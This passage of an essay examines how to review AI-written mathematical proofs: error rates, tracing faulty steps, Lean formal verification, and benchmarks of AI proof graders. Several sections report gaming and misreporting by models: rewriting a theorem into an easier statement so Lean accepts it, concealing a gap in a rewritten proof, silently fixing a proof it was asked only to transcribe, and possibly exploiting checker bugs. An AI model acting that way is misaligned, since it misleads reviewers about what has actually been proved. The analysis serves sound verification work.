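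The patched proofs among the 14 revisions fit either the rigorous or the post-rigorous stage, since authors at both can usually correct a slip. But Tao's prediction is about authors repairing their own proofs, and the reported list of changes does not distinguish the model's repairs from those made by people. If OpenAI's staff or outside mathematicians found the patches, the revisions show that the errors were repairable but provide little evidence about the model.

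The same release contains errors that someone could patch and one that nobody patched in time. This mix doesn't support assigning the model to a single stage. A large group of human authors with varying ability would probably produce roughly the same mix.

### Why the corrections are not an error rate

Three out of 722 manuscripts is about 0.4 per cent, and 17 out of 722 is about 2.4 per cent. These are the shares that OpenAI had corrected after a few days, and the share with errors could be much higher.

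The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately. It came with a certificate from Lean, meaning that a computer had checked a formal version. Yet Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked towards this result for years, wrote after looking at the paper, "So much unclear and doesn't make sense." A proof this hard to read takes a long time to check, whether or not it is correct. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, says in its headline that mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release.

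To estimate the real rate of fatal errors, we would need to know how many manuscripts people had examined closely and how often they would miss such an error. Suppose they had examined 5 per cent of the 722 and would catch half the fatal errors. Three withdrawals would then suggest that about 17 per cent of the release was fatally flawed. If they had examined half the manuscripts instead, the estimate would fall to under 2 per cent. Both calculations assume that the examined manuscripts were typical, which is doubtful because mathematicians probably turned first to the most famous problems and to their own fields.

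The three withdrawals also came from one mistake, so counting failed papers overstates the number of independent errors. If a sign error in a widely used lemma had broken 30 papers, that count would have been ten times as high, even though the model had still made only one mistake.

Proofs with and without Lean certificates need separate error rates, because an average over the whole release would make the unformalised proofs look more reliable than they are. About 42 per cent of the manuscripts had been formalised, according to Signal Desk, and the rest had been checked less. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

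A rate for the published manuscripts would also not apply to the model's output as a whole. OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 per cent. The model presumably produced failed attempts on many of the others, and a person or a program decided which ones to leave out. Someone who gives a similar model a new problem gets an attempt that has not been selected this way.

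A random sample would give a much better estimate. Researchers could choose 60 groups whose main result has no Lean certificate, pick one manuscript from each, and have specialists check all 60 in full. If 5 per cent of such manuscripts were fatally flawed, the chance that a sample of 60 contained none would be less than 5 per cent. Finding no fatal error would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, provided the specialists miss very little. This would be a lot of work, because for research-level problems, as OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

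### Tracing what depends on the step

After finding a false step, the reviewer needs to see how much of the proof depends on it. The simplest method is to mark every later line that uses the false one, then every line that uses a marked line, until there are no new lines to mark. If the final theorem is unmarked, the error is harmless, and the author can correct or delete the line.

If the theorem is marked, the reviewer should check what the later lines use. This is often less than the author claimed, so a false lemma is not always fatal to the theorem. Suppose a proof falsely claims that the areas under f_n tend to 0, but the next page uses only the true fact that they never exceed 1. The author can then replace the false claim with this bound and keep the theorem.

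| What the later lines need | Example | What the author has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The false line is a side remark | Correct or delete it |
| A weaker statement that is true | The areas under f_n are at most 1 | State the weaker claim and prove it |
| The statement as written, which is true | The areas under h_n tend to 0 | Find a correct reason |
| The statement as written, which is false | The areas under f_n tend to 0 | Find a route that avoids it, if there is one |

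The tracing should continue into the other results a manuscript relies on, as the October withdrawals show. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof from the release about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either when they wrote. A reviewer could check all 62 pages and find no mistake, yet the proof could still fail because of an error in another file. If the proof and the two results each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be only about 86 per cent.

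Whether an error in one paper harms a later one depends on what the later paper uses. As with lemmas inside a single proof, a faulty proof of a true theorem does no harm to a paper that uses only the statement. But if a paper reuses the construction inside the proof, as two of the withdrawn manuscripts did, any fault in the construction carries over. Another paper in the release, 199 pages long, restricts where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, and Leech and colleagues count four other papers that cite it. Its main theorem has a Lean certificate, so a slip in its written proof would not affect papers that use only that theorem, though it could affect one that borrowed an argument from the text.

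### Testing the conclusion separately

While tracing, the reviewer can also test the claim independently of the proof, repeating the tests from the first reading but focusing on the point where the argument broke. If the faulty step ignored what happens near x = 0, the reviewer can look for a counterexample there. For f_n, the area is 1 for n = 1, 2 and 3, which is a reason to doubt that the area tends to 0.

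Finding a counterexample to the claim is the only quick way to be sure that an error is fatal. A working repair proves that the error was repairable, but without a counterexample, even ten failed repairs leave the question open. Every repair of one particular kind can fail although the claim is true, as k_n shows. When repairs have failed and no counterexample is known, "unproved" is a more accurate verdict than "false".

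Surviving the tests is only weak evidence for a claim, especially when the counterexamples might be large or rare, but the reviewer can still use it to decide whether to ask for a repair. Independent evidence is better. If another paper proves the same result by a different method, the theorem still holds and only the new proof is in question. The reviewer should check that the other paper doesn't rely on the same faulty lemma.

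### Asking for a repair

A model may answer an objection by rewriting the whole proof, so the wording of the request matters more than it does with a human author. The reviewer should quote the line, say exactly what is wrong, and ask the model to decide whether the objection is correct before it rewrites anything. The reviewer should also ask for the smallest change that would answer the objection and a list of every line the model changed. Without that list, the old gap may be hard to find in a polished new version.

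The sequence f_n shows how a proof can be rewritten and still have the same gap. A model told that 1/x is not integrable might revise its proof as follows. For any small δ > 0, the functions are at most 1/δ between δ and 1. This constant has a finite area over that interval, so dominated convergence applies and the area there tends to 0. Since δ can be as small as we like, the whole area tends to 0.

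Only the last sentence of this reply is wrong. It leaves out the area between 0 and δ, which equals 1 once n reaches 1/δ. The original mistake was failing to check a condition of a named theorem. The reply cites that theorem correctly and looks more careful, but it exchanges two limits without justification.

For h_n, the same rewrite needs only one more line. The area under h_n between 0 and δ is at most √δ for every n, so it becomes negligible as δ shrinks. A reviewer can therefore use f_n as the test of Fermat's Last Theorem uses exponent 2, and reject any repair of the proof about h_n that would also work for f_n. A repair that uses the bound 1/√x passes this test because f_n exceeds that bound.

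The model's agreement is not strong evidence that an objection is right. Suppose the reviewer is 50 per cent sure of an objection, and the model agrees with 95 per cent of valid objections and 60 per cent of mistaken ones. After the model agrees, the reviewer should be only about 61 per cent sure. If the model agreed with just 10 per cent of mistaken objections, the figure would be about 90 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a reviewer can roughly estimate the real ones by objecting to a few steps known to be correct. This is best done in a separate conversation, because a model that accepts a false objection may "repair" a correct step and introduce an error.

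It also helps to show the model the suspicious line by itself, since Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often reject steps from their own proofs when shown them in isolation. But the studies of graded proofs don't measure how often a model accepts a valid objection, resists a mistaken one or hides the gap in a rewrite.

Researchers could measure all three with one collection of AI-written proofs whose errors specialists have identified. They would send some of the proofs back to the model with a correct objection and others with a plausible but mistaken one. Specialists who did not know which objection the model had received would then judge the new versions, and count a proof as repaired only if the gap was gone. By sorting the results by kind of error, the researchers could also test the prediction from Tao's scheme that models repair a forgotten hypothesis more often than a blindly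 applied rule.

### Rechecking the whole proof

A repaired proof needs to be checked as a whole, because even a small change can affect distant parts of it. In Tao's Maclaurin paper, for example, the added condition on n made the faulty step correct but left the small values of n without a proof. A reviewer who checked only the corrected line would have missed the need for another case.

The reviewer should first compare the theorem's statement in the two versions. An author can remove almost any error by adding an assumption or claiming less. This is a good repair if everyone knows about it, but if nobody notices, other people may go on citing the stronger version. The reviewer should then compare the definitions and lemma statements, and recheck everything that depends on any that changed.

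If the mistake came from a formula or convention that appears several times, the reviewer should check the other places too. A wrong sign in a single line of algebra may affect nothing else, but a wrong sign in a definition will affect every page that uses it. A text search is often enough to find the other places, so this takes little time even in a long manuscript.

Each attempt at repair gives the reviewer another chance to accept a false proof. Suppose the theorem is false, so that every version of the proof contains a fatal error, and a careful reviewer misses such an error 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, the reviewer has about a 65 per cent chance of accepting at least one of ten versions. Human authors seldom send ten new proofs in an afternoon, but a model easily can. The reviewer can limit the risk by deciding in advance how many versions to read, and by giving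 any later version that seems to work to a second reader who has not seen the earlier ones.

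## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to the reviewer

A proof assistant such as Lean can do most of this rechecking. It checks every version of a proof equally strictly, so a flawed proof is no more likely to pass on the tenth attempt than on the first. But Lean checks a proof only against a formal statement written by a person or a model, and that statement may differ from the theorem in the paper.

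### From definitions to axioms

Lean's work is easiest to follow on a simple theorem, such as the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. It goes through four steps:

1. The author defines a whole number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. Lean checks that the definition is well formed, for instance that it adds numbers to numbers.
2. The author states that for all whole numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. Again, Lean checks only that the statement is well formed.
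3. The author proves it. By the definition, a = k + k and b = m + m for some k and m, so a + b = (k + m) + (k + m). Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the hypotheses or theorems it has already checked.
4. On request, Lean lists the axioms that the theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems.

The kernel, a small part of Lean, determines whether a proof is accepted. Authors usually write short commands, which Lean expands into a complete proof for the kernel to check. A bad command can make a proof fail, but it can't get a false step accepted unless the kernel has a bug.

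Most Lean proofs need at most three axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice, and mathematicians routinely accept all three. Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry" for missing proofs, and a file that uses it still compiles, with a warning. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a main theorem can depend on such a gap indirectly, through a lemma used by another lemma. The list of axioms the theorem depends on reveals the gap.

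If the kernel accepts a complete proof, no step in it has an unchecked hypothesis, a wrong sign or a missing case, and no lemma relies on itself. So at least the formal version of the proof is free of the formal errors that Tao describes at all three stages. But the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements" (*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026).

Lean exposes only some wrong definitions. If the author had defined even numbers by n = k + k + 1, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even would be false, because 1 would be even and 1 + 1 would not. No proof would succeed, and the author would look for the mistake. If the author had written n = k, every number would be even, and Lean would accept the theorem even though it would be trivial.

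### Hales on reliability and speed

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack equal spheres, wrote a guest post on Tao's blog explaining why mathematicians can trust the logic behind Lean (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Lean uses type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "whole number", and the rules make it a syntax error to write down paradoxes like the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory of this kind, and how to translate a version of the type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets.

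A proof assistant may have bugs even if its logic is sound. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people using AI found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026. Some users worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. He wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Users can also run a proof through several independent checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

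Hales's other subject is autoformalisation, in which an AI reads a paper and writes the formal proof. He calls it a practical reality in 2026. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and is about 500,000 lines long. When Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem in September 2025, people still had to help whenever the AI got stuck. A year later, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

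People who spend years formalising a proof in Lean have to think about its definitions. If a model writes the formal proof in 11 days, it's possible that nobody has read them, so a reviewer has less reason to assume that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

### A statement that is true for the wrong reason

In Lean, functions have a value even where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, sets 1/0 equal to 0, so authors don't have to prove at every division that the denominator is not zero. This does not make Lean inconsistent, because theorems that need a non-zero denominator, such as x/x = 1, include that condition.

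Suppose an author wants to express the fact that 1/x can be as close to 0 as we like. In other words, for every positive ε there is a real number x with |1/x| < ε. The author writes:

```
∃ x : ℝ, ∀ ε : ℝ, ε > 0 → |1 / x| < ε
```

This puts "there is an x" before "for every ε", so a single x must now work for every ε. No non-zero x does, because |1/x| is positive, so ε can equal |1/x|, and then |1/x| is not smaller than ε. But Lean accepts a proof that chooses x = 0, because it defines 1/0 as 0, and |0| is smaller than every positive ε.

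If the author adds the condition that x is not zero, the statement becomes false, so no proof will work. With the quantifiers in the right order, the statement is still true under this condition, because x = 2/ε gives |1/x| = ε/2.

By a similar convention, Mathlib assigns 0 to the integral of any function that is not integrable, so Lean can prove that the integral of 1/x² from −1 to 1 is 0. The area under the curve is infinite, so neither 0 nor the calculus student's −2 is the correct area.

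A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. For example, every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers. The contradiction is obvious here but may be hard to see among a dozen technical conditions.

### Is a mistranslated statement a post-rigorous error?

In Tao's account, a post-rigorous author may have a sound idea but express it wrongly in formal language. Experts make such mistakes when they write formal statements. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) formalised by hand the statements, but not the proofs, of the main theorems of 50 papers, and reviewed each one in depth. AI models then audited the statements and helped the team find mistakes in 11 of them.

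In seven other cases, the audit found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number. The bound fails for ℓ = 1, because log 1 is 0. The omission closely resembles the missing case n = 3 in Tao's Maclaurin paper.

The comparison is weaker for the effects of a mistake. An author who writes a wrong line in prose may still carry on from the right thought, in which case the mistake does no further harm. Lean checks later steps against what the author actually wrote, so a wrong definition affects everything that uses it. This can make the mistake easier to find. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. That version is false because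 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it in Lean.

An accepted proof is therefore some evidence that the statement is right. Buzzard applies this reasoning to an AI-written formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof works.

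But that evidence is good only if the author kept trying to prove the original theorem. A model that must produce something Lean accepts can change the statement until a proof goes through. In the mailing-list exchange *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Thomas (2026) quotes Derek M. Jones's warning that a model may rewrite a problem as something easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent. Lean rejects proofs of statements too strong to be true, so the changed statements that survive will tend to be weaker than the original or vacuous.

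Tao's stages describe people who fail to express what they mean, so they don't cover a model that replaces the problem with a different one. A reviewer can forgive a mathematician's slip in a statement because there is probably a good idea behind it, but a model that makes the same slip may have no proof of the intended theorem.

### Mistranslations in AI-produced proofs

Translation can also repair a bad proof without anyone noticing. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot's task was to write up the argument it was given, but it returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factorisation. A reader could wrongly conclude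 that Lean had confirmed the original proof.

Bastounis and colleagues then looked at OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorems need m + 5, because their proofs sum a different series. Another bound in the Lean version also differs from the paper's, as does the argument for it.

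These mismatches are in lemmas and their proofs. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct, but they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to cite the lemma from the paper, because Lean has checked only the weaker version.

Other projects have found faults in the statements themselves. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that uses AI to formalise research in economics and computation, reports that the most common problem so far has been formal statements that don't match the originals. In some cases, a Lean theorem assumed a claim it should have proved. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, many of them open problems, had accepted 511 corrections for mistranslation by 2 October 2026, according to Browning and colleagues.

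Short statements can still be hard to audit. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI published in August. The statements made up 0.26 per cent of the code but introduced 218 definitions of their own. One statement had its own definition of NP, a standard class of computational problems, so a reviewer would have to compare that definition with the usual one before trusting the theorem.

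A dispute over another August result, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, shows which objections to a formal proof can succeed. A critic argued that the groups in the proof lack a property the conjecture requires. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way, and the dispute is about the lemmas that establish it. If the kernel accepted those lemmas, the groups have the property as defined, so the critic would need to find a fault in a definition or in the kernel. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that Zhou has since found a separate counterexample with AI assistance, so the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw.

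The status of the October results is less clear. About 42 per cent have Lean certificates, but Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard reported in a Xena post on 12 November that people had still not tested many of them systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

He also found that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. We therefore can't treat 42 per cent as the share of results whose main theorem Lean has checked.

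### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, using the four questions from Buzzard's post.

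The first was whether the formal statement is right. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, which experts had carefully reviewed. It states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

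The zeta function has no value at 1, but the Lean construction that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* has to give it one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that this value, about −0.977, comes partly from the rule that 1/0 = 0. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis lacked the exception for s = 1, which was added after Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the artificial value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Because the value isn't 0, the versions with and without the exception are equivalent.

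The second question was whether the code compiled, and dozens of people reported that it did. The third was whether it proved the right statement. The community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes how one of the tools, Comparator, takes one file that states the theorem with the proof left blank and another that supplies the proof. The comparison protects readers from a file that gives a familiar name a new meaning.

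The last question was whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The checkers nanoda and con-leche both accepted the whole proof, nanoda in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Two older checkers could neither accept nor reject the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on other computers and got the same result. He also checked a version of about 76,000 lines, released on 25 November, which passed six checkers.

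The release also proves a more general hypothesis about related functions. Its formal statements of that result are new, so readers had less earlier review to rely on. Artificial Wasteland shows that two of these statements would be false if "greater than 0" were replaced with "at least 0", because some of the functions have zeros with real part exactly 0.

These checks are excellent evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they do not explain why. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge said written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to it, but the guide depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove.

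### The objection of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

In 1979, as Kallel and El Louadi recount, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that formal checking could give people the same confidence as ordinary mathematics. They argued that a theorem becomes reliable because people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, and that long mechanical verifications never go through this process because they are unreadable.

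In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer added an objection about specifications, that a formal proof relates formal objects to one another but cannot show that they match what they are meant to represent. Kallel and El Louadi apply this to theorems. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an ordinary one, we would first have to formalise the ordinary one. We would then have to ask whether that version is right, so at some point a person has to judge what the words mean.

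Defenders of formal proof can accept this and still think formalisation worthwhile. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* argues that once the kernel checks the steps, readers can spend their time judging whether a result is significant and its proof insightful. For the Riemann hypothesis, they have to read about 20 lines of statements, plus any definitions they do not already trust, instead of 17 million lines. Readers of ordinary papers also have to check what the statements mean, as the seven misstated theorems from the *Annals* show.

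The mathematician Emily Riehl has argued for requiring formal proofs of AI-written mathematics in particular. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a chat thread among Lean users, she said that human proofs come with more evidence than appears on the page, so readers can often supply missing arguments, and a theorem is often true even when its written proof contains a mistake. On this view, a formal check makes up for the evidence that a model's prose does not provide.

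Fetzer's argument shows that software can't make the final judgement on a statement, but it can still find mistakes in one. The AI audits by Browning and colleagues found errors that expert reviewers had missed and that people then confirmed. The 1979 objection about understanding is harder to answer. Tao, referring to his three stages in the same thread, wrote that a machine-generated proof can be completely correct and lack the "additional insight and understanding" that comes from human work. A reader can be certain that such a theorem is true without learning anything they could use to prove another.

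Speed can also make things worse. A mathematician who read a proof line by line used to check in passing that its statement made sense. Kallel and El Louadi point out that this check disappears when nobody reads the proof. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support large-scale formalisation in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

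### A checklist for auditing a formal statement

1. Find the Lean theorem that corresponds to the paper's main result, and make sure it is not just a lemma or corollary.
2. List every definition the statement relies on, directly or indirectly. Start with those that do not come from Mathlib, and test each on an object that should satisfy it and one that should not.
3. Go through the written theorem clause by clause and find the part of the Lean statement that expresses each one. Then go through the Lean statement and look for anything the paper does not contain, such as an extra hypothesis. *AIProver* (2026) warns that people tend to skip this second direction.
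4. Check the order of "for every" and "there is", and write down what each constant may depend on.
5. Look for divisions by zero, integrals that may not exist and other places where Lean supplies an artificial value. Subtraction of natural numbers is one of them, because Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0.
6. Find at least one interesting example that satisfies all the hypotheses. Also try the smallest cases and those where an inequality becomes an equality.
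7. Spend a little time looking for a very short proof or a counterexample. If a famous open problem has a three-line proof, the statement is probably wrong.
8. Remove the comments from the code and ask someone who has not seen the paper to translate the statement back into ordinary language. *Beyond the Library* (2026) uses an AI for this step and removes the comments so that they can't mislead it.
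9. Write the agreed statement in a separate file and use Comparator to confirm that the code proves it. Compile AI-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage other files.
10. List the axioms, look for missing proofs and run at least one independent checker.
11. Record who read the statement, which definitions they checked and which versions of Lean and Mathlib they used. The same text can mean something different if a later version changes a definition.

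## Using AI reviewers without being misled by them

Many AI-written proofs come without Lean code, and a human reviewer may not have time to formalise one and audit the formal statement. An AI reviewer, a language model asked to grade a proof or find errors in it, can respond within minutes. The usefulness of its answer depends on what it was asked to do and whether it tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof.

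### What to ask for

People use AI reviewers in three main ways. They can ask the reviewer to grade a proof against a rubric, which lists the steps a good proof should contain and the points for each, or to find the first wrong step. They can also ask for a counterexample to the theorem, which is a global objection that doesn't require finding the faulty line.

An AI reviewer's verdict on the flawed proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4 can depend on what the reviewer is asked to check. The proof relies on the false claim that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with the same remainder. A rubric might give two points for assuming that there are finitely many such primes, two for building a new number from them, two for finding a suitable prime factor and one for the contradiction. The argument has all four parts, so a careless grader could give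 it 7 out of 7. A reviewer looking for wrong steps should test the claim on 9, where it fails because the only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. A reviewer looking for counterexamples to the theorem will find none, because the theorem is true.

None of the studies below sorts its results by Tao's stages, but the way each method works suggests which errors it should catch.

| Request | Errors it should catch | Errors it can miss |
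|---|---|---|
| Grade against a rubric | Pre-rigorous arguments that never reach the main steps; missing parts at any stage | A false claim in the place where the rubric expects a true one |
| First wrong step | Unchecked hypotheses, wrong signs and missing cases (rigorous); badly written lines (post-rigorous) | Later and more serious errors; gaps that only show in the whole argument |
| Counterexample to the theorem | Errors from any stage that make the theorem false | Every error in a proof of a true theorem |

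A reviewer who stops at the first wrong step can misjudge how serious the problem is. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026), experts annotated 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. They read each proof to the end because models often make a minor error before the one that invalidates the proof. It is therefore better to ask an AI reviewer to list every error and say, for each one, whether the theorem still follows despite it.

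In the proof about primes, the author can repair the false step by squaring the product of the listed primes before multiplying by 4. If P is the product, the new number is 4P² + 1, or (2P)² + 1, and by a standard theorem all prime factors of such a number leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. An AI reviewer that reports only the false claim does not tell the reader how close the proof is to being correct.

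### ProofGrader

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues introduced ProofGrader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (October 2025). They collected 145 problems from six competitions, including the Putnam and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had three models each write a proof for every problem. Five experts graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers then tested which models, instructions and background material produced grades closest to the experts'.

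ProofGrader's final design runs OpenAI's o3 five times on each proof and combines the grades. Each run uses a reference solution and a marking scheme that another model wrote from that solution. With the median of the five grades, ProofGrader differed from the experts' grades by 0.926 points on average and was within one point of them 77.7 per cent of the time. Experts who graded the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time.

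The background material made a large difference. Without it, a single run of o3 came within one point of the experts only 49.5 per cent of the time. It also overrated the worst proofs, those graded 0 to 2, by an average of 1.7 points. Someone reviewing a new theorem has no reference solution, so this result is more relevant to them than ProofGrader's.

Ma and colleagues report that ProofGrader gave too much credit in 10.8 per cent of cases and too little in 12.2 per cent. These figures probably refer to errors of more than one point, because their sum, 23 per cent, is close to the 22.3 per cent of grades that were off by that much.

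Some of the over-graded proofs followed the rubric's structure or used sophisticated methods, but their central claims were false. ProofGrader also treated some fatal errors, such as a failed reduction to a simpler problem, as minor gaps in justification. When it was too harsh, it had often deducted points twice for one flaw or penalised an early slip in an otherwise correct proof. Tao expects post-rigorous authors to make harmless slips, so a grader that penalises such slips too harshly will undervalue their work.

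A different AI verifier had a similar weakness. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's and examined the 17 proofs where they disagreed. The verifier was wrong about 13 of them, accepting a bad proof in 10 cases. Most of the bad proofs used a technique that could have worked if the author had completed the argument.

### Newer graders

Cheap models can now grade competition proofs about as well as expensive ones if they have a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared models on whether a proof should pass, meaning a grade of at least 6 out of 7. On a sample of 200 proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human graders 87.5 per cent of the time and cost $0.32 in total. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5 per cent of the time and cost $32.45. The difference in agreement is too small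 to show which model is better. Failing every proof would have given 71.5 per cent agreement, because the human graders failed that share of the sample.

AI reviewers do worse on harder tests. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) created 48 flawed proofs by planting errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured grading agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts scored 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them.

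MABGrader has a model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then judge those arguments, spending more time on the grades that look promising. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from 0.46 with ProofGrader's prompt to 0.63 with MABGrader, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and marking scheme, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem.

The 888 proofs annotated for Kong and colleagues are a better guide to that situation, because the AI reviewers saw only the problem and the proof. The last two columns of the table are calculated for a reviewer who initially thinks a proof is equally likely to be valid or invalid.

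| AI reviewer | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Chance that an accepted proof is valid | Chance that a rejected proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 75% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 65% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 61% | 9% |

Approval from Claude Opus 4.8 is very weak evidence that a proof is valid, but its rejection is strong evidence against the proof. GPT-5.5 is stricter, so its approval is stronger evidence than Claude's and its rejection is weaker. Nearly all of the valid proofs GPT-5.5 rejected had only harmless omissions or unusual notation.

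An AI reviewer can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1 per cent for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. An author who followed its advice on the other rejected proofs might repair the wrong line.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier on expert annotations. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if the proof passes every check. On 94 proofs not used in its training, it accepted 79.4 per cent of the valid ones and rejected 85.0 per cent of the invalid ones, compared with 63.2 and 80.0 per cent for GPT-5.5.

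These proofs were harder to judge than average, because the researchers chose ones on which an AI verifier kept changing its verdict. The models in the table are also no longer the newest, and AI reviewers have been improving quickly. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025) reported that GPT-5, the best of five models, located only 39.1 per cent of errors planted in machine-learning papers, even with ten guesses per paper. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI verifiers on real errors that authors had later corrected in mathematics papers. After eight attempts, the verifiers still missed about 40 per cent of the known errors.

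They also flagged several other passages per paper. Some of these may have been real errors that the authors had not noticed, but models asked to be strict are known to raise false alarms. The prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) that were best at finding errors wrongly flagged up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs. In a test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found false alarm rates below 10 per cent for most systems. Comments on mathematics were the main source of these false alarms.

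A newer benchmark may help to measure how serious errors are, which matters most to a reviewer. MathErrataBench, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), contains 717 issues in 200 preprints and rates each issue by the repair it needs. Most come from authors' corrections to their own papers. Nearly a third are overclaims, which go beyond what the paper shows, and Lean would not detect an overclaim in the surrounding prose.

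### MathArena's search for counterexamples

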